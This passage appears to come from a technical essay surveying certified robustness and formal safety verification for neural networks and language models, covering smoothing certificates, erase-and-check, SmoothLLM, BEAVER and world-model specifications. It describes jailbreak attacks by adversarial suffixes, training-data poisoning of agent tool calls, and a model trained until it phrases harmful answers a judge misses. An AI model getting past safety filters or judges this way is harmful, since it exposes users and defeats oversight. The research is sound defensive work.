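0.95 − 1 + 0.9^5 = 0.540,

and after six it is 0.481, so the certified radius is 5. With two equally weighted labels the general formula is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down,

which gives 5.67 before rounding. Even a perfect score of 1 would give a radius of only 6 at this deletion rate. A rate of 0.99 would raise the radius for a score of 0.95 to 59, but the classifier would then have to work from one word in a hundred.

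Computing μ exactly requires running the classifier on every possible pattern of deletions, and the number of patterns doubles with each extra word. In practice, one draws a few thousand random copies and computes a lower confidence bound on μ.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method on software that detects malicious programs from their bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. With 99.9% deleted, the median radius rose to 688 bytes and accuracy fell to 83.7%. Program files are long enough to be classified from the few bytes that remain, but at the 99.5% deletion rate a 20-word sentence would lose every word about nine times out of ten.

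The same group extended the method to English text in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which deletes whole words and allows more than two labels. The top label's score and the runner-up's can each move by at most 1 − p^r, so the prediction stays the same if the gap between them exceeds twice that amount. The base classifier is RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. Each certificate uses 4,000 random copies and has a confidence level of 95%.

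| Task | Average length in words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

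The median radius of 6 for spam and LUN is the largest possible at a deletion rate of 90%. A radius of 8 on SatNews covers more than 10^54 texts, nearly all of them nonsense, because any word can be inserted. For film reviews, the median set has at least 10^14 members, still far fewer than the typical synonym set of 2019. Neither kind of set contains the other, since the edit set allows only two changes but accepts any word.

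Allowing arbitrary word substitutions means an edit can change a sentence's meaning, which synonym lists were meant to prevent. Huang, Marchant and colleagues note that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one substitution apart. If a sentiment classifier has a certified radius of 1 at the first sentence, it must give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. In the 2024 experiments, accuracy fell most on film reviews, which also tied for the smallest radius. The researchers say that sentiment may depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection draws on features spread over the whole text. The method thus works best on tasks where no small edit changes the right answer, but the proof cannot show which tasks those are.

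There is no guarantee beyond the radius. Five attack programs lowered the smoothed AG News classifier's accuracy from 92.0% to between 54.4% and 78.1%, depending on the program. The unsmoothed classifier was less accurate under each attack.

### Erase-and-check

A filter that flags dangerous prompts is a classifier, so deletion smoothing could protect it too. But an attacker wants to get harmful prompts past the filter and has little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this asymmetry to get a simpler and stronger guarantee.

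Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to P to get it past the filter. The defence, called erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole input, then on the input without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to its last d. It flags the input if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them is P itself, because the attacker added at most d tokens. The filter flags P, so erase-and-check flags the altered prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

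So on any collection of harmful prompts, erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of the altered prompts as the filter catches of the originals. To obtain the certified accuracy, Kumar and colleagues only had to run the filter on unaltered prompts, which they took from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a filter, caught 92%. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the purpose, caught all 120 of the prompts set aside for testing. With so few tests, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%.

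The same percentages hold for every d, but a larger d increases running time and false alarms, because there are more versions to check and a harmless prompt passes only if the filter passes all of them. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability of 1%, checking 21 versions would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The researchers reduced this problem by including erased versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

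If the attacker may also insert a block of tokens in the middle, the procedure has to try erasing each block of up to d tokens. If the added tokens may be scattered, it has to try erasing each subset of up to d tokens. A 100-token prompt has about 1.2 billion subsets of exactly six. In the experiment, which used DistilBERT and short prompts, checking all subsets of up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for up to two. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the erased prompts. These detected more than 90% of the attacks in their tests but provide no guarantee.

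All of these guarantees concern added tokens. If someone rewords a harmful request, erasing tokens will usually not recover the original. The theorem protects the reworded request, treated as a new P, against additions if the filter flags it without them. Erase-and-check thus reduces the question of whether a defence withstands padding to whether the filter recognizes every plain phrasing of every harmful request. The theorem does not help answer that second question, since it would also hold for a filter that flags everything, whose certified accuracy would be 100%.

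Inserting a word can also make a harmful prompt safe. Adding "not" to "How to poison a dog" gives "How not to poison a dog", which a careful owner might ask. If the filter flags the shorter prompt, erase-and-check with insertions must flag the longer one too. A more accurate filter would not help, because this result follows from the guarantee itself.

### SmoothLLM and its certificates

SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, examines the model's answers instead of the prompt. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A program called a judge labels each answer 1 if it amounts to a successful attack and 0 if it does not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority.

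It relies on attack strings being fragile. The certificate applies to prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix, and it assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever k or more of the suffix's characters change. Under this assumption, one can compute the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix, and from that the chance that the harmless answers win the vote.

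Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks did not drop to zero at any k. It decayed roughly exponentially and, in the fitted curves, levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fit was

success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one: when at least k characters of the suffix change, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives back the original assumption. If α is the probability that a single altered copy produces a harmless answer, then

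α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k of the changed characters lie in the suffix].

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organization tolerates ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 0.05 at k = 5.49, which rounds up to 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. On average 10 of those changes fall in the suffix, and there is a 97.8% chance that at least 6 do, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra wanted a 95% chance that the defence succeeds and say that ten copies are typically enough. By their formula, which counts a tie as a success, ten copies give a chance of more than 99.99%.

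The data may not support that last figure, because the definition limits ε for each suffix separately, whereas a curve fitted to success rates describes attacks on average. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survived every alteration and the other 95% survived none. The average success rate would still be 5%, but the first group would get through however many copies voted.

The bound for random deletion holds for any classifier and any attacker within the radius, whereas SmoothLLM's bound holds only for attacks that resemble the measured ones. Its threat model also excludes attackers who adapt their suffix to the altered copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted curves may not carry over to other attacks and models. They also note that attacks with more natural wording tolerate more changed characters and so require a larger k. The formula counts a defence as successful whenever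 the judge returns 0, even if the judge has misclassified a dangerous answer as safe.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to large language models available only through queries. It certifies answers to classification questions and arithmetic word problems against word substitutions. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The procedure then repeatedly replaces a random selection of those words with synonyms. It represents each resulting sentence as a vector, clusters the vectors, and discards every sentence outside the largest cluster, on the assumption that sentences that kept the original meaning lie close together. The language model answers the remaining sentences, and the procedure returns the majority answer.

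The bound is a relative of the one for random deletion. Suppose the shortened input has n words, the procedure leaves s of them in place, and an attacker has changed d. The probability that at least one changed word stays in place is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. Wang, Jin and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which stands for the chance that a surviving change affects the answer. The answer counts as certified if its probability exceeds that of every other answer by more than 2γΔ.

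On ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies per input, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, the set of arithmetic problems. An earlier method that masks words without replacing them reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 on the same shortened inputs.

These radii are less secure than they look because they rely on an estimate of γ. The true γ is a worst case over all possible alterations, which nobody can compute, so the researchers substitute the winning answer's own probability, assuming that two events are roughly independent. This substitution can decide whether an answer passes. For example, changing one of ten words when four are left in place gives Δ = 0.4. If the winner of a two-way choice has probability 0.88, it leads by 0.76. That is enough with γ = 0.88, where the required lead is 0.704, but not with γ = 1, where it is 0.8.

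The proof also seems not to match the procedure. The proof assumes that a filled-in sentence depends only on the words left in place, but the procedure looks up synonyms of the words it replaces, so a word the attacker has changed can still influence its own replacement. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened input, so the bound does not cover changes to the full text that might alter which words the language model keeps.

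Unlike random deletion, CluCERT uses judgments of meaning in its procedure. It uses a language model to select the words that matter, a dictionary and word vectors to find synonyms, and sentence vectors to determine which variants have kept the original meaning. The mathematics takes these judgments as given.

### From labels to generated text

Most smoothing methods certify a label. SmoothLLM can handle free text only because its judge turns each answer into a yes or a no. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) lists this restriction to classification as a drawback of smoothing, along with the need to run a model many times for each prompt.

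Their own certificates require less computation but assume that nobody is choosing the worst prompt. The certificates cover random alterations, such as typing errors, invisible characters and changes of format, and bound, with a given probability, how far a model's internal values or scores will move. The bound has one part for the average shift and one for the scatter around it. Subtracting a constant from a score can cancel some of the average shift, which improves the bound and, in some of their tasks, the accuracy. This is useful for a company worried about careless typing, but an attacker can search for the rare prompts that the bound doesn't cover.

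Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify generated words, but against an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the prompt. They split the data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token. One altered training example can corrupt only one model. If the leading token has 70 votes and the next has 20, the attacker must change at least 25 examples to create a tie. Certifying later tokens takes extra care because changing an early token can alter all the votes that follow.

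They distinguish two guarantees. "Stability" means that no output token changes, which is local robustness applied to training data. They consider it too strict for text, since an answer that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as harmless. "Validity" means only that the attacker cannot make the model produce something from a predefined harmful set. This comes closer to what people want from a safety guarantee, and in their experiments it held for an AI agent's tool calls when an attacker could alter up to 0.5% of the training data. But someone has to write down the harmful set, and the guarantee doesn't cover harmful sentences missing from it.

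## The case for letting a trained detector or judge define the property

People who cannot define harmful text can still train a network to recognize it. A network is a mathematical function, so a formal specification can refer to it. On this view, the missing predicate U needs no definition in words, because a developer can use a trained judge as U and prove statements about its outputs.

### A detector inside the formula

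The idea comes from work on images. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a car that must slow down at stop signs. A definition by hand would have to cover every position, shape and orientation a sign can have in a picture, which they think may be impossible. They therefore train a second network, g, to detect stop signs. If f is the network that steers the car, the requirement becomes

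for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Neuro-symbolic verification is so named because it combines logical formulas with neural networks. The formula has the familiar form "P(x) implies Q(x, y)", with the detector's output as the condition P.

To check the requirement, the verifier gives each neuron in both networks a variable and a constraint that ties the variable to the neuron's inputs. It then adds the opposite of the requirement, that g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate", and searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any solution includes an input image that violates the requirement, and if no solution exists, the requirement holds for every possible image. The search works the same way whichever network serves as the specification, so Xie and colleagues needed only small changes to an existing verifier, Marabou.

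Xie and colleagues tested a simpler requirement: whenever a detector for one class outputs "yes", a general classifier must give that class. On German traffic signs, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, the verifier proved this for all ten classes they tried. On handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which reached the half-hour limit. The networks were tiny; the traffic-sign classifier had 36 hidden neurons and its detectors had 15. The researchers think the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. Any classifier satisfies the requirement if the detector never outputs "yes", so a proof is informative only if the detector is known to work.

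A network can also define the set of inputs on which a property must hold. Counterexamples from a search over all pixel patterns often look like random noise, and a developer learns little from them. Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually reproduces unfamiliar images badly. They require the property only where the reproduction error is small, and the counterexamples they show for this version look much more like digits. This restriction helps with ordinary use but not against an attacker, who can submit an unfamiliar image.

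### How detector errors change the proved statement

The intended requirement concerns every image that contains a stop sign. The proved one concerns every image for which g outputs "yes".

Suppose the detector misses 20 of 1,000 photographs of stop signs. The proof guarantees braking for the other 980, but it would still hold if the car accelerated at the 20. If the detector and the controller both learned from photographs that never showed a sign covered in stickers, both may fail on such a sign, and the verifier will not count the failure as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the detector on different data from the controller, and preferably giving it a different architecture.

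False alarms can make a perfect controller fail the check. If g outputs "yes" for a red balloon, the formula requires the car to brake for it, which a perfect controller would not do. Because the verifier searches all possible images, a single false alarm anywhere is enough to block the proof. The counterexamples on handwritten digits could be mistakes of either network, and someone has to look at each picture to find out which.

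According to *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, appliedAI's short review of this work, verifiers can handle only rather small networks, and defining, training and verifying the reference networks is a separate challenge.

### Patterns in the network's own neurons

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) take the definition from inside the network being verified, so they don't need a second network. They start from a weakness of norm balls. One test picture of a handwritten 1 is 0.53 away from the nearest training picture, measured by the largest difference at any pixel. An altered picture that the network misreads as an 8 is only 0.2 away from the same training picture. Any ball around the training picture that is large enough to include the test picture therefore also includes the misread one.

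Pictures of the same digit tend to activate the same neurons even when their pixels differ a lot. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. A neural activation pattern consists of a list of neurons that must be active and a list that must be inactive, with the rest left free. In a toy network with six neurons, the pattern for one class required neurons 1, 4 and 6 to be active and neurons 3 and 5 to be inactive. To find the pattern for a digit, Geng and colleagues run the network on all the training pictures of that digit. They put a neuron on the first list if it is active for at least a share δ of the pictures, and on the second if it is inactive for at least that share.

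The verifier then checks that every possible picture that follows the pattern gets the right label. This check succeeded for the digit 1 with δ = 0.99, and 84% of the test pictures of a 1 (959 of 1,135) follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues call this pattern, to some extent, a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in that collection. They also proved that no picture can follow the patterns of two digits at once.

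With δ = 1, the pattern covers 1,124 of the 1,135 pictures of a 1, but eight test pictures of other digits also follow it, and we can no longer prove that no picture follows two patterns. With δ = 0.9, only 126 pictures of a 1 follow the pattern.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with norm balls on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They chose seven photographs with known adversarial examples nearby. With δ = 0.9, the verifier proved three of them safe from one particular wrong label, at a radius ten times the usual one. This was possible because the pattern excludes the images that the network misclassifies.

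A definition taken from the network inherits the network's mistakes. If training had led the network to treat thin 7s as 1s, thin 7s would follow the pattern for 1 and the proof would still succeed. Geng and colleagues show a test picture labelled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1. They suggest that such labels are themselves doubtful, because people also find the pictures ambiguous. They may well be right, but deciding that takes a person looking at the picture, and the pattern was supposed to replace that person's judgment.

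The method is also far from working on language models. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) presents ways to find the smallest pattern that still permits a proof, since smaller patterns cover more inputs. For large modern networks, these ways can only estimate the smallest patterns, and verifying the estimates remains impractical.

### From an English sentence to a verifier

The newest version of the idea uses trained models to write the specification itself. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, start from a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." No fixed set of pixels expresses this, because the beak is in a different place in every photograph. Their system handles one photograph at a time:

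1. A language model, the parser, extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. A detector that accepts free-text descriptions, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the object.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the system returns "unknown".
4. A generator defines the perturbation set as the images that result from applying the operation inside the box, and requires the classifier's answer to stay the same on all of them.
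5. An unmodified verifier checks this requirement and returns "safe" or a counterexample.

The result is ordinary local robustness in which a detector defines the perturbation set. For tabular data, the second step is trivial because each attribute has a fixed column, such as age in "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50". Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for sound recordings, in which the detector would find a time interval, but they did not build it.

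They tested the parser and the detector on questions about 200 species of birds and about loan applications, and marked the results by hand. The parser was either GPT 5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash. Its accuracy for objects and operations ranged from 85% to 100%, and was lowest for naming objects in the bird questions. Detection was much harder. The table gives the share of bird questions for which the detector found the right region. A "tight" detector reports only boxes with high confidence, while a "loose" one accepts lower confidence and drops any box that encloses another.

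| Parser's wording | Detector | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| detailed | loose | 55% |
| detailed | tight | 23% |
| minimal | loose | 55% |
| minimal | tight | 38% |
| at least one of the four | | 83% |

For loan applications, where the detector only has to look up a column, the figure was 100%.

The 83% is an upper limit on what choosing among these settings can achieve, because reaching it requires someone to recognize the right box. The person in the approval step could do this, but would have to inspect every photograph. Elboher and colleagues hope that better rules or combinations of settings will narrow the gap.

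They also write that users keep the verifier's soundness and completeness. This is true for the query that reaches the verifier but not for the English sentence, since with the best single setting and no human check, 45% of the queries would concern the wrong pixels. If the operation allows any change within the box, a box that is too large gives a harder requirement that still includes the intended one, while a box that cuts off half the beak gives a proof that covers only the other half.

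Even when the box is right, the formal property can lose part of the sentence's meaning. The sentence requires the bird to be "classified correctly", but local robustness only requires the answer to stay the same, so it also holds when that answer is wrong. The bird classifier was wrong on about a quarter of pictures. The parser must also choose from nine operations, and in one worked example it translates cars that "are not clear" as cars with added noise, although fog or blur would fit the words equally well.

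### BEAVER: bounding a judge's verdict on generated text

The methods above concern classifiers. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, which they released in December 2025 and later revised, apply the idea to text that a language model generates. The judge is any program that takes a complete response and always returns the same verdict for it, such as a search for forbidden strings, a code analyser or a trained classifier. For a prompt p, the quantity of interest is the total probability of acceptable responses,

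P = the sum of μ(s) over all complete responses s that satisfy the judge,

where μ(s) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in s. This is the bounded-probability specification from earlier with the judge in place of U, for one prompt at a time.

BEAVER finds a lower and an upper bound on P by repeatedly taking the most probable unresolved piece of text. If the text is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is complete, the judge accepts or rejects it. The lower bound is the total probability of everything the judge has accepted, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of everything it has rejected. These bounds are valid whenever the search stops. In a toy example about computer commands, the judge had accepted responses with a total probability of 0.58 and rejected one with probability 0.09 when the search stopped,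 so P lay between 0.58 and 0.91.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request with instructions meant to break the model's safety training.

- In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails.
- In the code task, it fails if it matches one of 64 rules for insecure C and C++ code.
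- In the toxicity task, it fails if Detoxify, a trained classifier, gives any initial part of it a score of at least 0.5.

A prompt is risky if the upper bound on P is below 0.9, which means more than 10% of responses fail. It is safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts in each category.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
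| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The BEAVER paper compares its method with a verifier that draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with 4.4 times fewer model runs. On code, it identified 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer runs. On privacy, the two methods classified the prompts nearly the same way, but random drawing needed about 13 times as many runs. The 300 prompts are a random sample from a larger population, so the counts also support the statement, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the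 privacy prompts in that population are risky for every model.

These guarantees apply to generated text, which most methods for certifying labels cannot offer, but they are narrow. Responses could be at most 16 tokens long in the privacy task and 32 in the others, and longer responses take more computation to verify. The bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities, so a company that makes unlikely tokens rarer has to verify that version separately. Computing the bounds requires access to those probabilities, so outsiders cannot compute them for a closed model.

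BEAVER is also better at showing that a prompt is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A "safe" prompt may still produce a failing response one time in ten, far too often for weapons advice. Proving a much smaller α requires resolving nearly all of the probability, and the unresolved share shrinks slowly. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, a search ten times finer took about seven times as many runs and reduced that share only from 22% to 18%.

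### Guarantees relative to a judge

The obvious objection is that the proof assumes the judge's verdicts are right. Proving that they are would require the missing specification of harm. Xie and colleagues argue that nobody can define a stop sign by hand, and their argument applies equally to anyone who wants to verify the stop-sign detector.

Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that every evaluation therefore needs a fixed judge that a computer can run. Their guarantees are relative to that judge, "as for every verifier". A proof of the aircraft rule from earlier is likewise only as good as the engineers' choice of figures. Wadhwa and colleagues add that benchmarks and human attack tests use the same judges, so an unreliable judge undermines those just as much.

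A fixed judge is also more practical than an unwritten understanding of harm, because people can test it on labelled examples, publish its errors and replace it with a better one. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference networks for this purpose.

One can state exactly what a relative guarantee is worth. For any prompt,

Pr[harmful] ≤ Pr[the judge rejects] + Pr[harmful, but the judge accepts].

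BEAVER proves an upper limit on the first term, but people have to estimate the second by reading responses. If the first is at most 1% and the second is about 2%, the chance of a harmful response is at most about 3%, and a better judge would lower that figure more than a longer search could. If the tolerable level is one in ten thousand, the judge's misses would have to be rarer than that, and people would have to read tens of thousands of responses to confirm so low a rate.

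The size of the second term varies with the task. The privacy judge nearly matches the requirement itself, although it would pass a response that spelled out an address in words. The toxicity judge depends on an adjustable threshold. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Wadhwa and colleagues rightly say that a laxer detector defines a weaker property but does not make the certificate less sound. Still, a reader who sees only the word "toxicity" will not know which property the proof concerns.

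Their study of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, includes a clear example of a misleading verdict. For one model, the code judge accepted the draft code in 164 chains, and BEAVER then certified the answer as risky in 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the judge had accepted the draft because it stopped before the insecure line, so those mismatches are not evidence that the model planned safe code and then wrote something else.

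Unlike the aircraft rule, which an engineer can read in a minute and argue with, a trained judge consists of millions of numbers, and people can find its errors only by trying examples. The error rate they measure also applies only to the source of text those examples came from. If a developer trains a model until the judge stops rejecting its answers, the model may phrase harmful answers in ways the judge misses, so someone would have to measure the second term again for each new model.

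BEAVER's judges receive only the response, so they cannot account for who will read it, even though uplift depends on the reader.

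## The case for specifying effects in a model of the world

A page of laboratory advice does harm only through what someone does after reading it. A judge that sees only the page has to guess what the reader will do and what will result, so a more direct specification would describe the consequences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want to verify how a system's inputs relate to outcomes in the world, and they point out that a verifier without a model of the world can only compare inputs with outputs.

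Their framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In their formal definition, a policy π chooses an action on the basis of what it has done and observed so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets a modeller say that a chance lies between 10% and 30% without picking a figure. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the system passes if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. A typical requirement would be

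Pr[a harmful state occurs within n steps, when π acts in m] ≤ α.

The verifier may prove this, bound the probability, or give an estimate that converges on a bound as it computes for longer.

The earlier attempt to specify uplift left p, the chance that a person completes a harmful task, undefined. One could compute p from m, once for a world in which the person reads the answer and once for a world in which they don't, so the difficulty would then be building m.

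### Grades of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways of obtaining a specification into eight levels:

- Level 0: there is no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges evaluates the system.
- Level 2: people write the requirement in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal rules by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
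- Level 4: the specification is a logical formula, but trained networks link some of its terms to physical states.
- Level 5: AI systems write the parts of a formal specification, and people audit all of them.
- Level 6: people write formal rules by hand for comprehensive properties, which takes substantial effort.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything that people might want, in every context.

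The levels rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by how likely it is to work. A language model that applies a written content policy is at level 2. Xie and colleagues' stop-sign formula, in which a trained detector supplies one term, resembles level 4.

The other two parts have similar scales. World models range from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and looser models of social behaviour.

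### Aircraft collision avoidance

The aircraft rule from earlier is a level 3 specification. It comes from ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified an early prototype of these networks. Seven variables describe an encounter:

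- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet;
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, in radians from the aircraft's own heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians;
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second;
- τ, the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically, in seconds;
- the previous advice.

There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

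One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians means the intruder is flying almost exactly the opposite way. Every term is a quantity that instruments can measure.

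Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. With 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, there are up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the value ReLU gives for its input, repairs the mismatch as the search continues, and considers the two cases separately only for units that need repeated repair. It proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the property applied to, in under eight hours of computing. Like other verifiers that use rounded arithmetic, it does not guarantee soundness.

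One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. 35 of 36 networks violated this property, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification needed correcting. Another counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain that network. People could tell the two cases apart because they understood what the variables meant.

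But none of these proofs shows that the aircraft will miss each other. In the head-on property, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn, which changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet. The property rules out one absurd piece of advice, but it relates only the network's inputs and outputs and doesn't cover what then happens to the aircraft. Katz and colleagues left the proof that following the advice avoids collisions to future work. They suggested combining their method with earlier work that had used a model of the aircraft's motion to find regions where an ACAS X controller, in table form, could not lead to a collision. Such a proof is possible because the network's inputs are also the variables in the equations of motion.

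### State variables for weapons advice

The state variables for "this answer helps build a weapon" would be the things p depends on, such as the reader's knowledge, manual skill, equipment and helpers. None of these has a standard unit, and a chatbot can observe hardly any of them.

A simple model shows how such variables would be used. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a novice has an independent 50% chance at each. The novice's chance of finishing is 0.5^5, or about 3.1%. An answer that raises the chance at one step to 90% raises the total to 5.6%, an uplift of 2.5 percentage points. For a skilled reader who has a 50% chance at that step but 90% at each of the other four, the same answer raises the total from 32.8% to 59.0%, an uplift of 26 points. If the uplift threshold is τ = 5 points, the answer is safe for the novice and unsafe for the skilled reader.

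The arithmetic is easy to verify, but its result depends on the claim that this text raises this reader's chance from 50% to 90%. In the aircraft case, geometry gives the next position from the speeds and angles. No comparable law predicts a reader's new chance of success from a page of text and what the reader already knows. A developer could train a network to estimate that chance, but then the specification would again rest on a trained judge. Trials with human participants could supply some of the figures, though only for the texts and people tested.

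Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They say a robust specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts in complicated ways. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. They add that "harm" has unclear boundaries. Measurable proxies for harm may track it under normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimizes for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

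### Proofs about models and facts about the world

The general objection to this approach is older than neural-network verification. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers hadn't foreseen. The warning program did what its model of the world required, but that model didn't include the moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof of the program's correctness would have prevented the false alarm.

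Smith separates the relationship between a program and a model from the relationship between the model and the world. Mathematicians have a precise theory of the first, but he says nobody has a theory of the second. A proof of correctness concerns only the first, since it shows that a program agrees with a specification when both are written in terms of the model. He therefore wants computer scientists to call it "relative consistency". A program can also satisfy its specification without doing what people intended. If a specification asks for two numbers whose product is 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 satisfies it, although whoever wrote the specification probably wanted 2 and 7. The blogger egdaylight finds the same concern in a later column by Nancy Leveson, who wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

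Smith thinks some domains are easier to model than others. He calls a domain systematic if its objects, properties and relationships are clearly defined in advance, and he counts the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport as relatively systematic. He says telephone companies can model connections and call volumes, but that it would be impossible to model what people say to each other on the phone. Language models now predict the content of conversations quite well, so his example is dated. However, a language model used as a world model would be a black-box simulator, the lowest grade above having no world model at all, because nobody could audit it the way an engineer audits the equations of motion.

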